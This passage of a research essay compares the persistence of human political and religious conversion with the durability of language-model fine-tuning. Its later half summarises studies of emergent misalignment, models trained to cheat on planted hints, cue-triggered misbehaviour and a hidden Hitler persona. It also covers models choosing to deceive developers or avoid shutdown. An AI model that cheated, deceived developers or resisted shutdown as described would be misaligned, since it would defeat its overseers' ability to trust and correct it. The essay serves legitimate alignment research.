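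Newcomb, Duane Alwin and Ronald Cohen followed the women into the 1980s for the book *Political Attitudes over the Life Span* (1991). In their research proposal, listed on Grantome, they expected to reach about 400 of them by telephone. In the 1984 election, about three quarters of the Bennington women preferred the Democrat, Walter Mondale, to Ronald Reagan, compared with about a quarter of other college-educated women their age.

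Political loyalties are usually stable in adulthood, however. Henry and Sears (2009) describe party identification as one of the most stable attitudes that long-running surveys have measured. David Sears and Carolyn Funk measured the party and ideology of 1,272 highly intelligent Americans four times between 1940 and 1977, from about age 30 to retirement. The correlation was about 0.80 between consecutive surveys, which were at least ten years apart, and 0.65 over the full 37 years. These people had not all been to an unusual college, so something other than Bennington must usually keep people's politics steady after 30. The Bennington women were unusual because so many had moved away from their parents' politics before that age.

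The Bennington students were also still at an age when values normally develop. Their history shows that a change made between 18 and 22 can last fifty years, but it doesn't show that a change made at 45 would last.

It also doesn't show that their values changed. A student who always wanted the poor to have enough to eat could have arrived believing that charity would feed them and left believing that the government had to. Newcomb's closest evidence on values is that liberal students cared more about theory and harmony, and conservative students more about economics and power, but they may have already differed in this way when they arrived.

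Newcomb attributed much of the persistence to the people around the women after college. In the 1960s follow-up, those who had stayed liberal mostly had husbands and friends who agreed with them, while those who had become conservative again had more often married conservatives. The follow-up was therefore only a partial test of whether the women's old conservatism would return without support for their new views, because many never lost that support.

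### How company holds a change in place

Friends can sustain a new outlook simply by approving of it. A newcomer who wants respect has a reason to move left when the leaders are liberal and popular, as they were at Bennington. Much of what she hears also comes from friends and teachers. Progressive ideas reached Bennington students in every subject, including music and science, because the community was small and the faculty largely agreed.

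New friends and spouses also keep people away from reminders of their old views. A student in Vermont didn't hear her father complain about Roosevelt at dinner. If she later returned to her old opinions, she might have to quarrel with her husband and most of her friends. The prospect of such conflict can keep people acting as before even after they stop believing, as it did during Megan Phelps-Roper's last months at Westboro.

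These influences should wear off differently when a person's company changes. Someone who only wanted approval will probably adopt the next group's opinions fairly soon. Someone who learned new facts will still know them, though she may hear new arguments on the other side. If someone was merely away from the old cues, her old reaction may return on her first long visit home.

The sociologist Doug McAdam found more evidence that the company people keep influences them when he studied applicants to Freedom Summer, a 1964 campaign to register Black voters in Mississippi. He traced 212 people who took part and 118 who applied but didn't go. Their application forms from before the summer showed that the two groups had been alike in many respects. According to the seminar notes, the participants were much more active in politics than the others soon afterwards and remained more active many years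 later. The most active were those who kept in touch with other volunteers. Activism also influenced the participants' choice of careers and spouses more than it did the others', and the participants had lower incomes and more divorces.

The forms make this stronger evidence than most accounts of conversion, because McAdam did not have to rely on people's memories of their earlier beliefs. But people who withdrew may have been less determined from the start, in ways the forms wouldn't show. Volunteers who stayed committed would also be more likely to keep in touch with each other, so the contact may have been a result of lasting commitment as well as a cause of it.

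### Joining the people one already likes

Sociologists of religion have found that friendship can come before belief. In *Becoming a World-Saver*, Lofland and Stark (1965) studied the first American followers of the Unification Church from early 1962 to mid-1963. The paper uses invented names. The church's missionary, Miss Lee, first won over a housewife, Bertha. Two of Bertha's neighbors followed, then the husband of one of them, then his friend from work. Lofland and Stark write that "final conversion was coming to accept the opinions of one's friends." Converts often grew fond of members while they still found the teaching doubtful or bizarre.

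Ties outside the group worked against conversion. Most converts had nobody nearby who was close enough to notice or object. Others avoided the subject, like the German immigrant who waited until months after he had accepted the faith to tell his mother, who then disowned him. A newly married student had become close to Miss Lee and another member, but the meetings embarrassed his wife. One night he rushed in before prayers and announced in tears that he was finished with the group. He still thought its message was probably true, and he took some months to lose his belief completely.

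Daily contact then turned people who agreed with the teaching into full-time members. Bertha and her friends had professed belief for many months, but they gave the church their money and time only after Miss Lee moved in with two of them. The German immigrant's sister was lukewarm during the 11 months it took members to persuade her to move in with them. Within two months of moving she was fully committed, and she later went back to Germany as a missionary.

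Lofland and Stark combined these observations into a model with seven conditions, all necessary for full conversion. A person must feel acute tension, look for religious solutions, think of himself as a seeker, and meet the group at a turning point in his life. He must then form a bond with a member, have no outside ties that hold him back, and spend a great deal of time with believers. All 15 converts for whom they had complete information fit the model.

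This is weaker support than it sounds. Even if 18% of all converts lacked one of the conditions, a sample of 15 would have about a 5% chance of including no such converts. More importantly, the researchers derived the model from the same people they used to support it. Conditions such as tension and a turning point are also easy to find in almost anyone's life, especially if converts exaggerate how unhappy they were.

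Later researchers kept only part of the model. Greil and Rudy (1984), in *What Have We Learned From Process Models Of Conversion?*, compared ten case studies of different groups. They rejected several conditions as badly conceived and found others only in some kinds of group. They singled out two conditions, bonds with members and intensive contact with them. Snow and Phillips also critically reassessed the model in *The Lofland Stark Conversion Model*. According to Breschel in the *Encyclopedia of Religion and Society*, Lofland later said the model was never meant for wider use and was only an example of how to build a model for one movement.

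Bonds with members are not enough by themselves, since Lofland and Stark mention quite a few romantic attachments that didn't lead to conversion. Having religious friends also didn't predict conversion in the small Hong Kong and Macau survey, though having a Christian friend is a much looser tie than living with one. Friendship may matter less in some settings than it did in one small commune.

### Parolees after Hurricane Katrina

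All these people chose their company. To get better evidence on how company affects people, researchers need an event that changes people's surroundings regardless of their choices. The sociologist David Kirk used Hurricane Katrina, which destroyed much of New Orleans in 2005. Normally, about 75% of prisoners from the New Orleans area returned to their home parish (the Louisiana equivalent of a county) after release. After the storm, many had no neighborhood to return to.

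Simply comparing parolees who moved with those who went home would be misleading, because a man who decides to start again elsewhere may already have decided to give up crime. Kirk therefore used the hurricane as an "instrument", meaning something that pushes people to move but has no other connection with their chances of reoffending. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

effect of moving = change in the share reimprisoned / change in the share who move

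Suppose the storm raises the share of parolees who settle in a new parish from 25% to 45%, and the share who return to prison falls from 40% to 37%. If the storm affects reimprisonment only by making people move, the extra 20 movers in every 100 parolees account for the whole drop of 3. Moving therefore lowers those people's chance of returning to prison by 3/20, or 15 percentage points.

Kirk's estimate from the real data was also 15 points, as Kirk, Barnes and colleagues (2017) report in *The impact of residential change and housing stability on recidivism*. In a follow-up, *Residential change as a turning point in the life course of crime*, he asked whether moving had only delayed the return to prison. If so, the movers' risk should at some point have exceeded that of the men who went home, but it never did in the first three years. Over eight years, movers were still 13 points less likely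 to return to prison, according to *Rental Assistance and a Fresh Start to Spur Criminal Desistance* (Kirk, 2023).

This is rare, nearly causal evidence that leaving old surroundings reduces relapse. It assumes that the storm affected relapse only by making people move, which may not fully hold because the storm also disrupted policing, courts and jobs. Movers may also have gone back to prison less often because the police in a new parish didn't know them.

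Other studies of moving have had mixed results. In Chicago, teenagers who moved within the city became more violent, while those who left it became less violent. Moving to Opportunity, a large American housing experiment, found no significant effect on arrests or imprisonment, which Kirk thinks may be because many families moved only a short distance. *Neighborhood Influences on Violent Reoffending Risk in Released Prisoners* found no significant difference in violent reoffending between 25,696 people who changed neighborhoods after release and 21,530 who stayed. These results don't contradict Kirk's, since a change of neighborhood can also be a short move. But they suggest that a new address makes little difference if old friends are still within reach.

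Kirk and his colleagues also ran a small randomized trial in Maryland that offered some released prisoners six months of free housing about 40 miles from home. In the first round, where the control group got free housing in their home area, none of the 15 men were arrested within a year. In the second, where the control group got no housing, police rearrested two of the eight men offered a move and four of the other seven. With so few men, the difference could easily be chance, and only half of those offered a move accepted.

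All of this evidence concerns crime, not values. One man in the Maryland control group, whom Kirk calls Eddie, went back to his father's house, where old friends soon offered him drugs to use and to sell. He told them he couldn't accept because he had urine tests twice a week, but he didn't say he no longer wanted the drugs. Before long he was arrested again. Moving 40 miles away might have kept Eddie out of trouble without changing what he wanted.

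### Choosing like-minded company

The Bennington women may have stayed liberal because of their husbands, or they may have chosen liberal husbands because they were going to stay liberal anyway. Newcomb took the second possibility seriously. Hyman (1960) quotes him as saying that individual differences "have much to do with the nature of the groups" people join and with how long they stay attached to them.

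The women's choice of husbands could by itself produce a strong association between having a liberal husband and staying liberal. Suppose that 100 women leave college as liberals, and that 50 will stay liberal and 50 will not, whomever they marry. If 40 of the first 50 choose liberal husbands and only 25 of the other 50 do, then 40 of the 65 women with liberal husbands (62%) will stay liberal, compared with 10 of the 35 with conservative husbands (29%). Women with liberal husbands would be about twice as likely to stay liberal, even though no husband had influenced his wife.

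Newcomb later designed a study that could distinguish choosing like-minded friends from being influenced by friends. According to Converse, Newcomb arranged student housing so that he could record the residents' attitudes before they met, then followed their friendships. Over time, students came to like the people whose attitudes had been similar to theirs on arrival. So similar attitudes helped produce the friendships, at least over a few months among young men who shared a house.

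Newcomb's own theory implies that being influenced by people is hard to separate from choosing them. If two people like each other but disagree about something important to both, their relationship is strained until one changes his mind or likes the other less. Lofland and Stark's newly married student faced this choice between his wife and his new friends. He stayed with his wife, and his beliefs came to fit that choice.

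People's choice of surroundings can't explain all of these changes. The Bennington students or their parents had picked the college, but the students arrived with conservative views and changed them there. Kirk's parolees did not choose the hurricane that displaced them. Most likely, the college changed the Bennington women's politics, and they then chose husbands and friends who suited their new views and helped to preserve them. Influence and choice may also combine when contact with old comrades predicts a return to terrorism, or when marriage precedes a return to church.

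### A value without its company

A conviction that lasts fifty years may be strong, or it may never have been tested. Sears made this point about political attitudes in general, which change only when the pressure on them exceeds their resistance. To find out whether a person would hold a value alone, researchers have to observe that person after the people who share it are gone.

To test whether company sustains a value, researchers also need people who lost that company for reasons unrelated to the value. A woman who divorces a liberal husband may do so because she has become conservative, so her politics afterward are weak evidence that the marriage had kept her liberal. Widowhood is a better test. By 1984 the Bennington women were in their sixties, and some had presumably lost their husbands. If widows of liberals had moved toward their neighbors' views while similar women with living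 husbands had not, their marriages had probably been sustaining their politics. Researchers would need to ask again after several years, because people can keep a belief for a while after losing the company that supported it, as the student did after he left Miss Lee. They would also have to ask in private, so that they didn't mistake a widow's silence at a conservative bridge club for a change in her views.

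Living among people who reject a new value is a harder test of whether it lasts. Schein doubted that a released prisoner's new attitudes could survive among such people, but Father Simon kept his.

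## What human conversion can and cannot show about fine-tuning

A language model contains billions of numbers, called weights, which turn text into probabilities for what comes next. In pretraining, developers start with random weights and run the model on an enormous amount of text. After each batch, they adjust the weights so that the words that actually came next become slightly more probable. Fine-tuning continues adjusting these weights with far less material, chosen to produce a particular behavior. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, it generates its own answers, which are scored, and training makes the kinds that score well more likely.

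In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained models on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), then used about 4 billion for supervised fine-tuning. Fine-tuning used less than 1% of the total tokens, which raises the question of whether it could replace what the models had already learned.

### Two ways to compare people with models

One comparison treats childhood as pretraining and conversion as fine-tuning. Another treats adopting an ideology as one round of fine-tuning and leaving it as the next. The same human case can support different conclusions depending on the comparison.

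The case of Father Vechten, a Dutch priest who went through Chinese thought reform, can be compared to fine-tuning in two ways. If his Catholic upbringing was the pretraining and prison was the fine-tuning, then the fact that he began to think like a priest again soon after his release suggests that good behavior added by fine-tuning may wear off. But if prison was one round of fine-tuning and his return to Catholic life was the next, his lasting, heightened sense of guilt suggests that bad behavior from one round may survive a later correction.

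Other cases complicate both lessons. Most of the first children raised in the Unification Church left it, and former white supremacists still react to things they learned long after childhood.

Most published comparisons concern upbringing. *From Model Training to Model Raising* (2025) proposes raising a model "much like a child", with human values built in from the start. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Analogy of AI alignment as raising a child*, compares alignment (making a model behave as people intend) to a Mormon family's sometimes unsuccessful efforts to pass on its religion. *Models can't remember their training neither can you* points out that early childhood shapes people even though they can't remember it. Published comparisons of fine-tuning with adult conversion, cult exit or deradicalization are hard to find.

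### Do models go back to their pretraining?

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that a fine-tuned model tends to spring back toward its pretraining. In their theory, further training disturbs what a model learned from a small dataset more than what it learned from a large one:

size of pretraining data × change in fit to it ≈ size of fine-tuning data × change in fit to it

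If the pretraining data is 100 times as large as the fine-tuning data, a disturbance will worsen the model's fit to the fine-tuning data about 100 times as much as its fit to the pretraining data. The derivation assumes the model learned from both datasets at once, but developers train in stages, so the theory needs experimental support.

In one experiment, Ji and colleagues saved three versions of a model as fine-tuning progressed. They then trained later versions on earlier versions' answers, and earlier versions on later versions' answers. Training on the earlier versions' answers produced a lower error in all 27 comparisons, although the difference was sometimes tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721). But the error may have been lower only because those answers were easier to predict.

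In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned models on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe answers and then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe answers were safer at first but became less safe than the others after training on the unsafe ones. Performance fell quickly and then leveled off, which the researchers interpret as a return to the pretrained state. The initial fall was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

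However, the unsafe examples also taught the models unsafe behavior directly, just as old companions may teach a lapsed believer the old outlook afresh.

Tice and colleagues separated the effects of pretraining more cleanly by pretraining four models that differed only in what their training text said about AI. They asked each model to choose between an acceptable action and a misaligned one, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown. The model pretrained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Removing most discussion of AI lowered this rate to 31%. Adding documents about badly behaved AI systems raised it to 51%, and adding documents about well-behaved ones lowered it to 9%, although the added documents made up only about 1% of the text. The documents about well-behaved systems had about as large an effect on questions for which the researchers had written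 no matching documents.

All four models then went through the same fine-tuning. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model pretrained with good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The fine-tuning had not erased the difference, but it may have been poorly suited to doing so, because its safety examples mostly concerned other problems, such as toxic language.

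The model pretrained with extra examples of bad behavior doesn't fit the childhood comparison, because after fine-tuning it was less misaligned than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to such behavior may make it easier for fine-tuning to target.

Other studies find that how well a behavior lasts depends on when in training the model learned it. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites research in which behavior learned in pretraining was harder to remove than behavior learned later. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), a desired behavior survived further training better if developers introduced it between pretraining and fine-tuning. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) offers a possible reason. In its simplified mathematical model, fine-tuning can reuse internal features that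 pretraining created but can't create new ones.

### Correcting one round of fine-tuning with another

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that training OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code made it malicious on unrelated subjects, which they called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced it with 6,000 examples of insecure code and with bad advice on health, law, cars and other subjects. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

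Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after such training and found that one pattern, which they call the "toxic persona", had become more active. In ordinary text, this pattern is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned versions.

The pattern seems to come from pretraining. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified a similar persona in a model before any harmful fine-tuning. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues searched a million web documents for text associated with such patterns and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

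Reversing the misalignment took very little training. Wang and colleagues measured a misalignment rate of 0.1% after retraining the model on 120 examples of secure code. Retraining on correct health advice lowered the rate almost as much, to 0.5%, but left more of the specific habit of writing insecure code. Some other bad behaviors also had not fully returned to their original levels.

The 120 examples probably shifted the model back to a character it had already learned in pretraining, rather than building a new one. Anthropic has proposed a general version of this idea, called the Persona Selection Model. According to *Building morally serious intelligence*, it holds that a model learns many characters in pretraining, and later training selects and refines one. If so, neither human comparison fits exactly, because a second round of fine-tuning can undo the first by changing which part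 of what the model learned in pretraining appears in its behavior.

*Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest thing to relapse rates. The researchers trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following a planted hint to a wrong answer. The hint changed correct answers to the planted one 26% of the time before this training and 70% afterward.

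The researchers then corrected the cheating in several ways, including supervised fine-tuning, ordinary reinforcement learning and a new method called PEARL, which starts the model partway through a bad answer and rewards it for recovering. Afterwards, they gave the corrected models more training.

| Correction | Cheating right afterwards | After 6,000 unrelated examples | After 2,000 cheating examples |
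|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.9% | 11.1% | 35.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 6.6% | 12.4% | 36.3% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 4.1% | 21.8% |

Some cheating came back after training on unrelated reasoning examples, even though they contained no cheating. But unrelated training hardly affected emergent misalignment. After supervised correction, training on 18,000 more examples of insecure code brought emergent misalignment back to nearly 15%, while after PEARL it stayed below 2% with the same examples.

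PEARL resembles the way Darren, the former white supremacist, notices a hostile thought and talks himself out of it. Practice at recovering may protect against relapse better than good examples alone, at least in models. But in a smaller model, supervised correction withstood 2,000 cheating examples better than PEARL did.

### Old cues

One of the four signs of suppression, the return of an old reaction to an old cue, has a clear counterpart in models. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. The model then looked almost completely aligned on the standard questions. When the researchers also told it to format its responses like code, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without the cue. The original model gave no misaligned answers.

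That remaining effect is small, and the cue mattered much more when the researchers mixed good and bad examples in a single round of training. With 20% insecure code in the mix, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22% of the time with the coding instruction and almost never without it.

In another experiment, GPT-4o was fine-tuned on recipes. A fifth were fish recipes containing poison, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The model then answered ordinary questions normally. But when a user complained of boredom on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none for boredom on a road trip.

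These results resemble Teddy's goose bumps at the sight of swastikas, but the tests behind them are better controlled. Researchers can ask the same model the same question thousands of times, with and without the cue, without earlier questions affecting later answers. They can also test a version that never had the bad training. Nobody has tested former white supremacists in this way.

### Fast relearning

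Models provide even better evidence on unusually fast relearning, because researchers can compare a retrained model with one that never learned the material. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's outputs in both languages, until the two behaved almost identically.

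When the researchers taught Korean to both models, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster, so it had kept some ability that its behavior had given almost no sign of. They also trained a third model, starting from random weights, to match the English-only model. It learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did, so the imitation had passed on the behavior without the hidden ability.

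Passing one model's behavior to another in this way is called distillation. Lee and colleagues found that it also helped when the first model had an ability and only suppressed it. Humans have no equivalent, since nobody can transfer a reformed extremist's current behavior to a newborn.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats from the training data before pretraining, so that their models never learned the unwanted material. The models resisted relearning through about 300 million tokens of later training on the subject, more than ten times as much as existing safeguards added after pretraining could withstand. Unrelated training also weakened the added safeguards but not the effect of filtering. However, the filtered models could still use the missing information if someone supplied it in the prompt.

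Slow relearning doesn't always mean that nothing remains. *DETER* (2026) describes models trained during pretraining to do badly on medical text. The largest needed about 20 times as much medical training to reach normal performance as a comparable model pretrained on data with medical text filtered out. The method may have damaged abilities that medicine shares with other subjects, so slower relearning doesn't prove that it removed medical knowledge more completely than filtering did.

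The cheating experiment also did not show faster relearning. The first 2,000 training examples, most of them showing cheating, brought the cheating rate to 70%, while another 2,000 after correction brought it to at most 36%. He and colleagues may have used different training settings in the two rounds, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that correction can leave some resistance to relearning as well as some of the old behavior.

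### Suppression first, overwriting later

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, found that the same fine-tuning can first suppress an ability and later erase it. They pretrained small models on an artificial language in which every symbol could expand in several equivalent ways, then fine-tuned them on text that used only half of these ways. The models soon stopped producing the missing forms, but they could still interpret those forms and still represented them internally as equivalent to the ones that remained. These abilities deteriorated only after much more training, often hundreds of times as much or more.

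The two changes also had different causes. The fine-tuning examples consistently pushed the model away from producing the missing forms. Nothing pushed it to forget what they meant, but random variation between batches kept nudging the weights until the old knowledge wore away. If each step has size η, then after t steps:

distance moved under a steady push ∝ η × t

distance moved under random nudges ∝ η × √t

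Random nudges partly cancel out, so the second distance grows with the square root of t. The number of steps needed to cover a fixed distance is proportional to 1/η for a steady push and 1/η² for random nudges. Tripling the step size should therefore make suppression three times as fast and erasure nine times as fast, and the experiments matched this prediction.

Luo and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a model pretrained on English and French, which stopped producing French within 100 steps of fine-tuning on English. If French text returned to the training data soon afterwards, the model recovered the language immediately, but it relearned French much less readily once its internal representation of the language had deteriorated. The researchers could also prevent the erasure in the artificial language by penalizing the model for moving far from its pretrained weights.

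So fine-tuning can first suppress a model's old disposition and later largely overwrite it, with no change in behavior between the two stages. Something similar might explain why Carter, the former white supremacist, took so long to lose his hatred, but nobody knows whether memories in the brain fade in this way.

Most of these relearning experiments concern knowledge or abilities, such as speaking French, rather than values. The experiments on misalignment and cheating are closer to tests of dispositions, but none includes Lee and colleagues' full comparison with a model that never had the disposition.

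### Lost support and stress

The other two signs apply poorly to models. A person's new outlook may depend on friends who share it. Developers can partly imitate the loss of those friends by removing the standing instruction they often put at the start of every conversation and seeing what happens. The comparison is imperfect because the instruction tells the model how to behave, while friends also offer affection and approval. Training on unrelated examples is another partial counterpart, because it stops reinforcing the corrected behavior without teaching the old one.

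Stress and haste have no real equivalent in a model, which doesn't get tired or frightened and has no limited store of attention that an argument in a restaurant could use up. However, earlier research cited by He and colleagues shows that safety training often affects mainly the first few words of an answer. A model that starts badly may therefore continue badly, as Bonnie did after her first insult. But the model would do so because training had less effect on the later words, not because it was struggling to hold something back.

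### Company, time and continued learning

People choose much of their later experience. The Bennington graduates married and befriended people who helped keep them liberal. A model does not choose its training text, so its developers have to decide whether later training will support an earlier change. Researchers could test how much choice matters by letting one copy of a model select its next training examples and giving another copy a random set.

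People also keep learning from experience, while a model's weights normally stay fixed between rounds of training. A conversation, or notes saved from an earlier one, can change what the model does next, but the same weights with the same input will give the same range of answers a year later. Time alone therefore can't bring back behavior that training removed from a stored model, whereas a rat's extinguished fear can return after a few uneventful weeks.

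Human relapse rates can't be used to predict relapse in models. The share of former Catholics who return, for example, depends on years of marriages, births and moves. A model's relapse rate is meaningful only if the kind and amount of later training are stated, as they are in the table by He and colleagues.

### The balance of early and late learning

A person who converts at 25 may spend the next fifty years in the new faith, whereas fine-tuning can be a tiny part of a model's training. If the relative amount of early and later learning were decisive, models should keep more of their early learning than people do.

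The evidence for this idea is mixed. Ji and colleagues found a stronger rebound in models with more pretraining, which supports it. But when Tice and colleagues added good examples only in the last 1% of pretraining, the model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time after fine-tuning, compared with 13.2% for a model that had received about ten times as many throughout pretraining. And 120 examples were enough to reverse most of the effect of 6,000. What the examples teach, and which existing patterns they strengthen, can matter more than their number.

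A baby also inherits dispositions that evolution shaped over a huge number of lives, while a model starts with random weights. Childhood therefore gives a person only part of what a model has to get from pretraining.

### Volunteers and copies

Former believers and extremists volunteer for studies, so the samples are self-selected. Researchers can avoid this kind of selection with models by starting with identical copies, giving the bad training to only some of them, and following them all.

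Fine-tuning studies still involve another kind of selection, because researchers choose which models and behaviors to study. He and colleagues deliberately trained the cheating that they later removed, but a developer may face an unwanted disposition that is less obvious or has several causes. Many of the models studied are also far smaller than the strongest current ones.

Even copies of a model with the same training can behave differently. Dubiński and colleagues trained ten versions of GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, together with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. They meant to confine the Hitler persona to conversations that included the instruction, and this worked in nine versions. But when the researchers told those nine to be funny in role-play, some never called themselves Hitler and others did so in up to 90% of answers. The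 history of a single model can therefore be misleading, as Father Simon's would be if he were the only prisoner interviewed.

Researchers can deal with this by training more copies. They could give some copies a disposition and then remove it, and never give it to others. Then they could present the old cues to all the copies, inspect their internal activity, and measure how quickly each acquires the disposition during the same further training. This is close to the study that would settle the question in people, and it is feasible with models. The answer would still hold only for the kinds of disposition and training tested.

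Human cases can help researchers decide what to test. Years after Megan Phelps-Roper left Westboro, raising a daughter brought back the church's ideas about parenting. A test written the year she left would probably not have included questions about children, just as the standard questions for GPT-4o did not mention fishing trips.
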